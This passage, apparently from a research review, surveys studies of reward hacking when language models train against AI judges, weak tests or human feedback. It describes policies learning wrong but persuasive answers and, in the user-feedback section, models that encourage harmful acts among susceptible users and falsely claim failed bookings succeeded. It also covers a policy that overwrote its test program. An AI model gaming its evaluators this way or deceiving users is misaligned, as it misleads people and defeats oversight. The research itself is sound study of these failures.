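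None of this work measures how often the judge is wrong. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, the gold model stands in for people, so a falling gold reward means that people would like the answers less. In the 2024 study, people liked the answers more after training, but they were wrong to do so. The law has no separate measure of correctness, so a rising gold reward could mean that the answers are getting better or just more persuasive.

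### A model trained on its own verdicts

Zhou measured approval and correctness separately. In the main experiment, the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 128 grade-school maths questions and then judged them itself, without the answer key. Zhou trained the model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes an accepted answer more probable relative to a rejected one. Zhou did three runs of two rounds each and tested the resulting models on 1,319 new questions.

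During training, the judge's approval rate rose from 72% to 94%, while the accuracy of the answers went from 20.9% to 20.2%. The share of wrong answers it approved rose from 65% to 91%. The published figures imply that it accepted about 96% of right answers both before and after training, so the extra approval went almost entirely to wrong answers. The gap between its approval rates for right and wrong answers shrank from 31 points to 6.

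In longer runs of five rounds, approval of wrong answers rose to about 90% and stayed there, while accuracy showed no clear change. The two-round runs had already reached that level, so most of the growth came early. The levelling-off is not very informative, because approval had little room left to rise.

A control run supports the view that the judge's verdicts caused the growth. When Zhou instead rewarded answers that exactly matched the answer key and kept everything else the same, the gap between approval and accuracy changed by less than a point, and accuracy rose by about 3 points.

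The wrong answers also persuaded judges that had taken no part in the training:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the policy's own judge) | 65.1% → 90.6% | 96.4% → 96.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% → 83.3% | 94.5% → 93.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% → 76.6% | 94.6% → 93.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% → 91.8% | 97.1% → 96.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% → 56.8% | 75.0% → 65.0% |

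The right-hand column follows from the false positive rates and margins that Zhou reports. Gemma, from a different developer, was nearly as easy to mislead as the policy's own judge. Llama accepted only 9 percentage points more of the wrong answers, and it also rejected more of the right ones. The readers in the 2024 study may have reacted similarly to the task-specific reward, under which they accepted more wrong answers and rejected more right ones.

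Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by making the policy answer in a short fixed format with its reasoning mode switched off. The same model solves 93% of these problems when it can work them out first. In runs with step-by-step reasoning, accuracy started at 76% to 88%, and the gap between approval and accuracy was only 9 to 13 points. The gap can't exceed one minus accuracy, so it had little room to grow. A small gap therefore doesn't show that the judge was good at rejecting wrong answers. In the one run of this kind for which Zhou gives the figure, the judge still accepted 54% of wrong answers after training, though there were far fewer of them.

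The effect also doesn't grow in every training run. Zhou repeated the experiment five times with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge. In three runs, approval rose by 16 to 21 points and the false positive rate rose from 54% to between 75% and 82%. In the other two, neither changed much. All five runs used the same starting model and training recipe, so the difference came from chance during training. The 2024 study trained only one policy per reward, so given this much variation between runs, it is weak evidence for the size of the effect.

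Selection alone can produce a similar curve. Zhou had the small model Qwen3-1.7B write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and then choose the one it judged best. With a single program to judge, approval exceeded the true pass rate by 20 points. With 16 to choose from, the difference was 59 points, while the true pass rate of the chosen programs rose only from 27% to 29%. By Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula, log n − (n − 1)/n, choosing from 16 amounts to at most 1.8 nats of optimisation, which is very little on their scale of 6 to 10 nats.

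### Twelve policies and judges, step by step

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, followed 42 training runs at intervals of a few steps, which gives more detail than measuring by round. The policies were two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, first trained to imitate 2,000 worked solutions. Before reinforcement learning, they solved 33% and 61%, respectively, of 200 held-out problems from the same grade-school collection that Zhou used. Unlike Zhou's main policy, they wrote out their working.

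Wang combined these policies with eight judges to make 12 pairs. Each judge saw the problem and the proposed solution but no answer key, and had to reply "Yes" or "No" without reasoning first. The reward was a rescaled version of the judge's preference for "Yes". Wang trained the policies for 150 to 250 steps using GRPO, with 64 answers per step and no KL penalty, and kept the judges fixed throughout.

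Judges differ in how lenient they are to begin with, so Wang set each one's cut-off at the score where it accepted 80% of the right answers before training. The false positive rate at that cut-off is FPR₀ before training and FPR later on. The measure of growth is then

fooled fraction = (FPR − FPR₀) / (1 − FPR₀)

The fooled fraction is the increase during training in the share of wrong answers a judge accepts, divided by the largest increase possible. It is 0 if the judge does no worse than at the start, and 1 if it accepts every wrong answer. If a judge goes from accepting 40% of wrong answers to accepting 70%, the fooled fraction is 0.5, because the share rose by 30 percentage points out of a possible 60.

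The onset is the first step at which the fraction reaches 0.3 and holds for two consecutive five-step windows. The plateau is the average over steps 101 to 150. For the smaller policy, which started at 33% accuracy, the results were:

| Judge | AUC | Wrong answers accepted at first | Onset (step) | Plateau | Accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.740 | 45% | 14 | 0.98 | 9% |
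| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.844 | 27% | 17 | 0.82 | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.885 | 16% | 49 | 0.37 | 33% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.762 | 45% | 19 | 0.83 | 11% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.842 | 28% | 23 | 0.67 | 30% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.759 | 43% | 13 | 0.99 | 2% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.829 | 27% | 17 | 0.85 | 21% |

AUC measures the quality of the judge before training. It is the probability that the judge scores a random right answer above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

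Against the weakest Qwen2.5 judge, the policy reached the onset after about 14 steps, or roughly 900 answers. By the end of training, the judge accepted 99% of wrong answers, and the policy had lost most of its ability to solve the problems. Against the strongest judge, the policy reached the onset after about 49 steps, the fraction settled near 0.37, and accuracy ended where it had started. Even so, the share of wrong answers this judge accepted rose from one in six to almost half.

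The increase is steepest at the start. Wang also calculated the fraction on 324 problems that both policies had always got wrong before training, which rules out the possibility that training merely removed the easy mistakes. With the smaller policy and the weakest Qwen2.5 judge, the fraction averaged 0.66, 0.94 and 0.98 over the first three 50-step periods. With the strongest Qwen2.5 judge, it averaged 0.12, 0.32 and 0.37 over the same periods. "Plateau" is only the name of a time window, and the fraction kept rising afterwards against the 3-billion-parameter Llama judge.

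### What the judges accepted

At step 57, the larger policy answered a question about how many pictures three children drew in total. Randy drew 5, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The policy correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28, but then added them up to 31 instead of 41. The strongest Qwen2.5 judge accepted the answer with a score of 0.82.

Wang's team read 220 answers that judges had accepted but the automatic check had marked wrong. The first error was usually a wrong plan, such as a missing step (127 answers), and less often an arithmetic error (54) or a misread quantity (28). Five answers were right, but the automatic check had misread them. The wrong answers were fluent, ordinary solutions, and in most pairs of wrong answers, the one judges accepted was shorter than the one they rejected. None relied on the strange strings of characters that can mislead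 an AI judge.

The initial policies already wrote answers like these. In Wang's example, the smaller policy gave two wrong answers to a question about a town's population before training. They scored 0.15 and 0.32, and the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted the second. At step 22, the same policy gave another short, confident, wrong answer, which scored 0.68. The change resembles the reweighting in the earlier worked example.

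### Accuracy as a misleading signal

A developer who tracked the accuracy of the answers produced during training would have seen it rise at first in 11 of the 12 pairs and then fall, much like the gold reward. In the four pairs checked, Wang traced most of the early rise to training making the answers less varied. During training, a policy draws its answers at random according to their probabilities, and an untrained policy often draws a poor answer to a question it would get right if it always chose the most likely next word. At step 50, with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the larger policy's randomly drawn answers were 23 points more accurate than before training, but the answers it gave when always choosing the most likely next word were only 3.5 points more accurate, within the margin of error.

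In 33 of the 42 runs, the judge began accepting many more wrong answers before sampled accuracy peaked, so a drop in accuracy would have come too late to warn of the problem.

On their most likely answers, none of the 12 pairs gained more than 4 points on average at any check. To test whether the judges caused this, Wang repeated the training with the answer key as the reward. The larger policy gained 5.4 points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so its lack of progress comes from the judges. The smaller one gained 2.2 points, with an interval that includes zero, so it might have learned little in 150 steps under any reward. But it didn't collapse with the answer key, ending at 32%, compared with 9% with the weakest Qwen2.5 judge. That judge's verdicts therefore explain the collapse, even if they don't explain the lack of improvement. Wang ran this control only twice per policy.

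### Judge quality and the gap between judge and policy

Better judges were harder to mislead. Across the 12 pairs, the rank correlation between a judge's AUC and the plateau was −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. This interval is probably too narrow, because Wang calculated it as if the pairs were independent, but several share a judge or a policy. Within each family of models, the larger judge had the lower plateau. Size predicted the plateau much less well across families, where the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters had plateaus of 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85.

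Zhou's results are a reason not to rely too heavily on how well a judge does at the start of training. Among three sizes of Qwen3, the 8-billion-parameter judge accepted the fewest wrong answers at the start (44%) and the most at the end (93%). Each judge evaluated answers from a policy of its own size, so the comparison is less clean than Wang's.

Another possibility is that the pace depends on how far the judge's ability exceeds the policy's. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) report that reward rose while accuracy fell in their Google DeepMind baseline, and write that the problem worsens "precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy". If the gap sets the pace, a judge with a bigger lead should take longer to fool. Wang chose two comparisons in advance to test this, and in both the judge with the bigger lead was fooled sooner.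 In one, the smaller policy trained against the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge and the larger policy against the 7-billion-parameter one. The 3-billion-parameter judge had the bigger lead over its policy in both size and measured skill, but its fooled fraction reached 0.5 after about 26 steps, compared with 90 for the 7-billion-parameter judge.

Those comparisons are evidence against the gap being the only cause, but they don't establish that judge quality matters more. The two explanations overlap too much to separate statistically with 12 pairs. For both the onset and the plateau, the interval for the difference between the two correlations reaches zero. Wang's experiment also provides little evidence about the most worrying case, in which the judge is clearly less capable than the policy. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved the problems about as well (58.5% against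 61%).

### Why growth can feed on itself

The formula given earlier for the best policy keeps the ratio of right answers to equally rewarded wrong ones fixed. But training against Wang's weaker judges lowered accuracy, so real training must be able to shift that ratio. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) explain that a neural network can't adjust each answer separately, because all its answers depend on the same parameters. A change that makes one kind of answer more likely also affects how likely others are.

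Let p be the share of answers that the judge accepts, and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If the judge never changes and accepts every right answer, then

rate of change of log(q/(1 − q)) = p(1 − p) × (L + qD²)

D measures the difference between the parameter change needed to favour accepted wrong answers and the one needed to favour right answers. L, the spillover, is positive if the change that favours right answers over rejected ones also favours accepted wrong answers over right ones, and negative if it does the reverse.

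The second term in the bracket is never negative and increases with q, so the pressure toward accepted wrong answers grows as they make up more of what training rewards. If L is negative and both L and D stay fixed, the share of wrong answers shrinks when q starts below −L/D² and grows when q starts above it. In real training, L and D change with the policy, so Moya and colleagues can't guarantee that growth will continue once it has begun.

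The factor p(1 − p) approaches zero when the judge accepts nearly everything, which would explain why growth stalled under the weak judges. It can't explain the plateau under the strongest Qwen2.5 judge, which accepted only 58% of the smaller policy's held-out answers at the end of training. In that case, the policy may have run out of persuasive wrong answers that were easy to find, but nobody has tested this.

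The same equation shows why Rad and colleagues' result, that wrong answers disappear during training with any judge better than chance, may not hold here. Their model treats all wrong answers as one group. Wang's strongest judge initially accepted 80% of right answers and 16% of wrong ones, far better than chance, but training still led the model towards the kinds of wrong answers the judge accepted.

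### Larger models and open-ended answers

Tests of tiny models on school mathematics provide only limited evidence, but Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found similar growth on open-ended medical and scientific questions. The main model they trained had 7 billion parameters. An AI judge checked each answer against a list of criteria written for that question, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria the judge marked as met. Every 25 training iterations, the researchers took the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met and asked three frontier models whether the answer really met them.

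With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, all three frontier models rejected 39% of the new credits on medical questions at the first check, and that share rose to 65% before levelling off. On scientific questions, it rose from 63% to 75%. With a much stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. On medical questions with the weak judge, policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters produced almost the same curve as the 7-billion-parameter one.

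These rates are very different from the judges' error rates before training. On the initial policy's answers, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited about 10% of all medical criteria. That figure is a share of all verdicts, while the rates during training are shares of new credits only. The rates for new credits describe what training was teaching. Throughout training, the judge made the same kinds of mistakes. It credited criteria that the answer only partly met, points that the answer never made, and claims that were merely on the right topic.

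The frontier models are an imperfect standard, so an outside benchmark is a useful check. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end of training.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) reports an experiment with an exact check available throughout. The policy had to explain a decision by citing the features behind it, and a weakened checker tested only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision. After 150 steps, that checker's score was 0.940, while the true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. In one answer from late in training, the policy cited eight features where three were enough. Training on the exact check raised the true score to 0.871, so the policy could have learned the task.

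### Weak tests as a reward

Weak unit tests, like the two used for the programming reward in the 2024 study, can also serve as the judge. In Zhang's runs, described earlier, training on such tests barely changed the share of rewarded programs that failed the larger set of tests, which was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last.

Because 400 steps may be too few to show growth, Zhang trained two further model families for 800 steps. None of the 12 runs met the criterion for growth that Zhang had set in advance. The test could detect a rise of about 0.4 points per 100 steps in one family, but in the other it would have missed a rise of four points over the whole run more than half the time.

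Zhang could predict which problems would later produce wrong programs. Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the model before training and measured what share of the programs that passed the weak tests failed the larger set. This share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the same share during training.

Wang's judges and Zhang's tests probably led to different results because they reward different things. An AI judge rewards features that any answer can have, such as fluency and a tidy layout, so a habit that works on one problem works on the next. It also gives graded scores, so the more convincing of two wrong answers scores higher. A test suite accepts some wrong programs, but which ones pass depends on the problem, so a trick that works on one problem rarely works on another. These wrong programs also earn the same full reward as right ones, so if a policy writes both, training doesn't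 favour the wrong ones.

The 2024 programming result from Wen and colleagues therefore has no direct parallel. Their competition problems were much harder than Zhang's, so a habit of handling only easy inputs could be rewarded on many of them. Zhang also counted how many rewarded programs were wrong, while Wen and colleagues counted how many wrong programs people accepted. The second number can rise even if the first stays flat.

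Other flaws in a test set-up can produce much steeper growth, but they don't do so reliably. In one experiment covered by Gupta and Joshi, the policy could overwrite the program that ran the tests. Only two of eight models began to do this through reinforcement learning alone. At its peak, this cheating made up 80% to 90% of answers. Gupta and Joshi also describe runs in which the policy tried to cheat, failed and stopped, then later cheated successfully, so a period without cheating in the middle of training is not a reliable sign of safety.

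### From AI judges to people

Wang's fooled fraction can also be calculated for the human evaluators from the false positive rates in the 2024 study. It is 0.41 for reading with the task-specific reward, 0.44 for reading with the general reward, and 0.26 for programming. The two reading figures are close to what the strongest Qwen2.5 judge reached, but the tasks and the amount of training differ, so the match may be a coincidence. It is also impossible to tell whether the fraction for human readers was near a plateau or still rising.

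The policies had not trained against those people, so the closest comparison is Zhou's tests on other judges. The same calculation gives 0.73 for the policy's own judge, 0.65 for Gemma and 0.17 for Llama. Wang found weaker transfer. Wrong answers that had fooled the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge hardly fooled a Llama judge, while those that had fooled the two larger Qwen judges sometimes did, with fractions between 0.07 and 0.36. A weak judge may have flaws that other judges don't share, and a policy that exploits those flaws would learn little that works on people. The figures for the largest judge include some right answers that the automatic check had misread, so the difference between the smallest judge and the larger ones is only suggestive.

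Human evaluators are unlikely to make the same mistakes as the AI judges. Anyone who adds 5, 8 and 28 will notice that the total isn't 31, and three minutes is plenty of time to do that. Wang's judges had to answer immediately, and judges that first commit to their own answer do far better, as a later section explains. People are in a similar position to Wang's judges only when they don't have enough time to check an answer, as with the long passages in the reading task.

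These experiments keep the judge frozen. A reward model in RLHF also normally stays fixed while the policy trains against it, but human evaluators can change. An evaluator who has caught two invented quotations will look harder at the third, and developers can collect new judgements on the policy's latest answers. Either could slow the growth of the effect or reverse it for a while, and none of these experiments would show that.

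The runs also lacked a KL penalty, which would have limited how far the policy moved from its starting point. In the runs where Wang measured this distance, it had reached 5 to 7 nats by the onset with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge and the smaller policy, and 13 to 16 nats with the 7-billion-parameter judge and the larger policy. If the penalty works like early stopping, as Gao and colleagues found, a strict enough one would have kept these runs from reaching the onset. It would also have reduced any real improvement the policy could have learned from the reward.

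Model size has a less obvious effect. Current frontier models get nearly all grade-school problems right, which leaves almost no wrong answers for anyone to accept. Zhou had to switch off a small model's reasoning to create the conditions for a large gap. Those conditions arise on their own with problems near the limit of a model's ability, where it is often wrong and the people checking it are least likely to know the answer.

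## Other evidence from people and released models

Researchers need to test people to learn whether they miss the mistakes that AI judges accept. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) had contractors check solutions to grade-school maths problems that a model wrote at several points during its training at OpenAI.

### Human accuracy over rounds of training

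The prover, a model from the GPT-4 family, wrote the solutions, and a verifier about a thousandth of its size scored how likely each one was to be right. In every round, the researchers trained a new verifier on right and wrong solutions from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds, then used PPO to train a fresh prover against that verifier.

The prompt gave the prover one of two roles. In the "helpful" role, it was rewarded for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role, for incorrect solutions that convinced the verifier. A solution less convincing than the average for the same problem got a reward of −1 in either role. A more convincing solution got a reward equal to its margin above the average if its correctness matched the role, and a penalty of the same size if it didn't.

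Under the sneaky prompt, the model was told to include a subtle flaw and warned of negative feedback if the flaw was too obvious. The sneaky solutions are therefore intended sophistry, not a product of ordinary training.

For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained one prover only to get the final answer right and another only to convince the verifier. In the main human test, 75 contractors had 45 seconds per solution and saw right and wrong ones equally often. They gave almost 16,000 verdicts. An earlier pilot had ten contractors and a limit of one minute. The paper plots human accuracy as curves, which went in these directions:

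| What earned the reward | Human accuracy during training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Being right | Fell | Main |
| Being right and convincing | Rose from round to round, ending at the initial model's level | Main |
| Being wrong and convincing | Started fairly high, then fell | Pilot |
| Being convincing | No significant change over three rounds | Pilot |

Contractors became slower and less accurate at judging answers even when the prover was rewarded only for correctness, especially on problems it solved only some of the time. The prover learned to solve each problem several ways in a single answer, and its later solutions were largely unintelligible although the final numbers were right. Because this reward did not favour persuasion, a fall in human accuracy alone does not show that training for approval misled anyone.

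Accuracy may have fallen without a rise in false positives, because people may well have rejected solutions they couldn't understand. When half the solutions are right, rejecting an extra 10% of the right ones lowers accuracy as much as accepting an extra 10% of the wrong ones. Kirchner and colleagues don't report these two kinds of error separately.

The helpful prover's solutions from early rounds were harder to judge than the initial model's, so the rise only brought them back to about the same level by the last round. By then the prover solved many more problems than the initial model, but still fewer than the prover trained only to be right. The paper calls this shortfall a "legibility tax".

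The flaws in the sneaky prover's solutions became smaller with each round. An early solution to a question about leftover lemonade consists of speculation about the seller's motives and relatives. A late one, about two flatmates sharing the cost of paint, has a single error. It gives 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so the flatmates buy four gallons instead of three and pay $100 each instead of $75. People caught fewer of the later flaws, but Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the pilot. Contractors saw the rounds in order over about a month, so tiredness could explain some of the decline, although practice would have helped them catch more flaws.

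Training a prover only to convince the verifier comes closest to RLHF, since the reward is a learned score with no separate check on correctness. The flat result comes from comparing solutions from the ends of three rounds. Kirchner and colleagues stopped each round only when the prover's accuracy had dropped below 20%, so all three sets of solutions came from provers that had already learned to exploit their verifiers. The comparison suggests that tougher verifiers didn't make solutions easier for people to judge, but it can't show whether the wrong solutions were more convincing than those from before training.

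### One persuasive adviser, or two

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), the study that supplied verdicts for the 2024 reading task, also tested how persuasiveness affects judges. It used questions about QuALITY stories that the judges could not read. In "consultancy", one model argued for an answer the researchers had assigned it, which was wrong half the time. In a debate, two models argued for opposite answers. A tool marked each quotation from the story as verified or unverified.

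Khan and colleagues made the models more persuasive without training them. A model wrote several versions of each argument, and a second model, which like the judge hadn't read the story, picked the one most likely to persuade the judge. With AI judges, the researchers varied the strength of this selection. As single advisers became more persuasive, the judges' accuracy fell, because persuasiveness increased more for advisers with the wrong answer than for those with the right one. When models debated each other instead, accuracy rose as they became more persuasive.

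The main test with people used only one level of persuasiveness, the best of 16 arguments, so it gives three points of comparison but doesn't show how results change as persuasiveness increases. The 21 judges answered 47 questions and gave 953 verdicts.

| Help for the judge | People's accuracy | AI judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| One adviser | 78% | 54% |
| Two debaters | 88% | 76% |

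People were better informed with a persuasive adviser who was wrong half the time than with no adviser. Most of the harm came when the adviser was wrong, and human accuracy was low in those cases. These figures don't show whether people would have done better or worse with a less persuasive adviser, and the decline for AI judges may not apply to people.

Khan and colleagues suggest that persuasion helps wrong advisers more because models tuned with RLHF already argue well for right answers and badly for wrong ones, which leaves more room for improvement on the wrong side. Their models did sometimes concede when told to defend a wrong answer. The worked example earlier has the same asymmetry, since only its wrong answers included clumsy ones that training could replace. This explanation remains a conjecture because the study included no models without RLHF.

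When Khan and colleagues took the majority of several verdicts from the AI judge, accuracy rose by 4 points in debates but fell by up to half a point in consultancy, where the judge hears from a single adviser. A majority vote would have cancelled out many of the mistakes in consultancy if they had been random, so the judge was apparently making the same mistakes repeatedly in response to the same argument.

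The 2024 reading experiment resembled consultancy, except that its policy chose which answer to defend. Before RLHF, its evaluators judged 57% to 59% of answers correctly with the story and three minutes. Khan's judges reached 78% with one adviser and no story. The comparison is loose, because Khan and colleagues kept only hard questions that every untimed reader had answered correctly, but it suggests that a few quotations known to be genuine can help a judge more than a long text and too little time to read it.

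### An assistant that has the facts

In the 2024 reading task, the policy usually had too little text to know the right answer. *Machine Bullshit* tested models that were given the relevant facts. In its Marketplace test, a shopper chooses among three products but sees only their prices. The shopper asks the assistant about one feature, and the assistant has a table of each product's features, which may have missing entries.

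The researchers set the table entry for the cheapest product so that it had the feature, lacked it, or left it unspecified, with 1,200 cases of each. They then compared two small Llama models with versions tuned by RLHF. For Llama-3-8b, the share of answers that presented the feature as present changed like this:

| Entry in the assistant's table | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
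| Unspecified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The table supported 73% of the claims that a product had the feature before RLHF, and 39% afterwards. For Llama-2-7b, the share fell from 65% to 39%. After training, a shopper who believed such a claim would usually have had no good reason to.

In one example, a customer wants a television with an OLED screen. Before RLHF, the assistant replied that the panel type was not specified for two of the sets. After RLHF, it said those two could deliver "superior picture quality with deeper blacks", which is what a buyer would hope to hear about an OLED screen.

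The tuned model apparently still represented the facts correctly. The researchers asked it about the same point in a multiple-choice question and used the probability of its first token to measure belief. They conclude that the model became less committed to reporting the truth rather than confused about it. First-token probabilities are a rough measure, but the experiment comes much closer than the 2024 reading task to the usual worry about RLHF, in which a model has information its evaluator lacks.

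*Machine Bullshit* also reports that RLHF amplified false claims more when the entry for a product feature was unspecified than when it was negative. This holds in percentage points (a rise of 64 against 56) and in odds, which the paper's test used. But the relative increase was larger for negative entries, where the rate of false claims rose to 5.8 times its starting level, compared with 4.0 times for unspecified entries.

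An AI judge, o3-mini, labelled paltering (misleading with true statements) and three other kinds of misleading language. Empty rhetoric is fluent text with no substance, weasel words are vague qualifiers such as "many experts say", and unverified claims are confident assertions without evidence. The increases after RLHF, apparently in percentage points, were far larger in the Marketplace than on two other sets of prompts:

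| | Marketplace | 100 other assistant roles | Political questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | 39.8 | 9.4 | 6.1 |
| Weasel words | 26.8 | 9.9 | 9.8 |
| Paltering | 57.8 | 7.9 | 4.1 |
| Unverified claims | 55.6 | 9.4 | 4.2 |

The habit spread weakly beyond shopping advice. These labels are also less reliable than the precise scores make them look. In two checks with 1,200 and 300 participants, people barely agreed about what counted. Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.03 and 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. The AI judge matched the majority of participants 70% to 90% of the time.

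It is less clear who gave the satisfaction ratings. The main text calls the raters "evaluators" and gives error bars over five evaluation runs, which sounds more like an AI model than a panel of people. The tuned models come from an earlier project, *RLHS* (Liang and colleagues, 2025), which combined simulations with experiments on people. The rise in top ratings therefore isn't firm evidence about human approval. The size of the rise is also ambiguous. The paper describes a rate above 80% as "a 48% increase", so the starting rate was about a third if this means percentage points, or more than half if it means a relative increase.

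A further analysis linked each kind of language to the evaluators' purchases. Paltering was associated with a loss of 0.49 before RLHF and 0.89 afterwards, on the study's scale of how well a purchase served the buyer. The loss from unverified claims stayed at about 0.55. After RLHF, paltering was more common and each instance did more damage, which fits a policy that has learned which true facts to leave out.

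### Feedback from users and from paid annotators

The raters in these studies mostly judge answers because researchers asked them to. A chatbot company can also train on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from its own customers, which are free and arrive continuously. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that training on this feedback creates a different and more dangerous incentive.

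A paid annotator usually reads a conversation that somebody else had. The policy has no information about that annotator, so it can gain reward only from tricks that work on annotators in general. But when users rate their own conversations, what they write reveals who they are, so a policy can learn to treat different kinds of users differently.

Suppose 2% of users reward a chatbot for encouraging a harmful plan (+1), everyone else punishes it (−1), and sensible advice gets 0 from all of them. If the policy can't tell users apart, encouragement gets an average reward of 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96, and training suppresses it. If it can, it encourages only the 2% and gets +1 each time. The earlier formula for the best policy applies to each prompt separately, and here the prompt includes the clues about the user. The share of susceptible users therefore isn't in the formula, and affects only how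 many examples the policy has to learn from.

With the rewards above, encouragement increases the policy's expected reward once a user is more likely than not to be susceptible, so the policy doesn't need to be certain. If the odds that a user is susceptible start at 1 to 49, the policy needs clues that are more than 49 times as common among susceptible users as among other users.

Williams and colleagues tested whether training would find such a strategy. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and used an algorithm called KTO, which learns from separate good and bad ratings and needs no comparisons. Other language models played the users. There were four kinds of conversation:

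- Users of a therapy chatbot described a harmful urge and liked replies that supported it. The model learned to encourage drug use, theft and violence.
- Users asked for a booking, and the booking tool failed out of their sight. The model learned to say that it had worked, or to talk them out of the trip.
- Users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and gave better ratings later if they had gone ahead and enjoyed it. The model learned to leave out the risks.
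- Users asked political questions, and the model learned to agree strongly with whatever view they held.

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training, including in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. In the therapy conversations, Williams and colleagues also tried making only some of the users susceptible. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage them and to give everyone else appropriate advice. A developer who read a random sample of its conversations would have found almost nothing wrong, and its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity were no different from the initial model's.

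The clues were strong, though, because the model that wrote the users' backgrounds had instructions to make susceptible users seem gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The effect persisted when the backgrounds didn't mention gullibility but still differed between the two groups in some other way. It is unknown how clearly real users reveal that they are susceptible, and Williams and colleagues say that some of their simulated feedback is unrealistic. They did not test real users, partly because repeatedly deploying such a model could harm people.

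Only the booking conversations involve users accepting a false statement as true. They match the hidden error messages in Lang and colleagues' theory, because the user sees the report of a booking but not what happened. When Williams and colleagues had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data, the policy stopped lying about bookings and instead discouraged users from making them, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination.

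Williams and colleagues call the 2024 results with human evaluators a likely conservative estimate for real users, since annotators should be harder to game. That holds only if users rate an answer before they see its consequences, as they did in the experiment. A traveller will eventually find out that there is no ticket, which an annotator never learns. A company that collected ratings after the trip might therefore get better feedback from its users than from its annotators.

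Some annotators also chat with the model themselves before rating its responses, as in some of Anthropic's early data collection. Their messages give the model the same sort of clues that a user's messages do.

### Wrong answers in place of non-answers

Researchers who train their own models can compare the same model before and after training. Studies of released models lack that control but cover the systems people use. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) compared 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on adding numbers of up to 100 digits, solving anagrams, naming cities, answering science questions and reformatting information.

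The study sorted about 4.2 million responses into correct, incorrect and "avoidant", meaning the model didn't answer the question. Tuned models were right more often than untuned ones, but also wrong more often because they avoided far fewer questions. GPT-4 avoided almost none. Models got more hard questions wrong than easy ones, but didn't avoid the hard ones much more often.

Most of the untuned models' avoidance was rambling that didn't answer the question, the sort a model produces when it simply continues a prompt, so it wasn't a sign of caution. When tuned models avoided a question, they more often said that they didn't know, which Zhou and colleagues count as an improvement. But such replies were too few to make up for the overall drop in avoidance.

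Replacing non-answers with wrong answers can hurt users even if no wrong answer becomes more convincing. Suppose a model goes from 40 right, 40 avoidant and 20 wrong answers per hundred questions to 50 right, 5 avoidant and 45 wrong, while users keep accepting 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. They would then accept 13.5 wrong answers per hundred questions instead of 6. The share of accepted answers that are wrong, which Palod and colleagues call "false trust", would rise from 16% to 25%, while the false positive rate would stay at 30%.

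Zhou and colleagues tested how often people miss wrong answers by asking online participants, mostly non-experts, to mark each output as correct, incorrect or avoidant, or to say they were unsure. They plot error against difficulty and give no overall rate. People reliably caught mistakes only in easy additions and in a wider range of anagrams, both of which are simple to check. On other questions, they often accepted wrong answers. A separate survey showed that people could tell which questions were hard, but they didn't reject more answers to those questions.

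These curves group people's mistakes by question difficulty, not by whether the model had been tuned. So they show that people miss many errors, but not that tuning made the errors harder to spot.

Nor can the comparison between models isolate RLHF, because "tuned" covers several treatments:

| Models | Tuning |
|---|---|
| text-davinci-001 and 002 | Imitation of human examples and of the best model outputs |
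| text-davinci-003 | RLHF with PPO |
| GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 | RLHF, safety training and output filters |
| Llama 2 chat models | Supervised safety training, RLHF and further safety methods |
| BLOOMz | Instruction tuning on many tasks, no RLHF |

The GPT models also grew and changed in other ways that OpenAI did not disclose. The BLOOM models give the cleanest comparison, because each of six BLOOMz models has an untuned counterpart with the same pre-training. Zhou and colleagues report that their observations hold for this family too, so instruction tuning alone can turn non-answers into wrong answers. RLHF may add to the effect in the other families, but a study of finished models can't measure how much.

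### Newer released models

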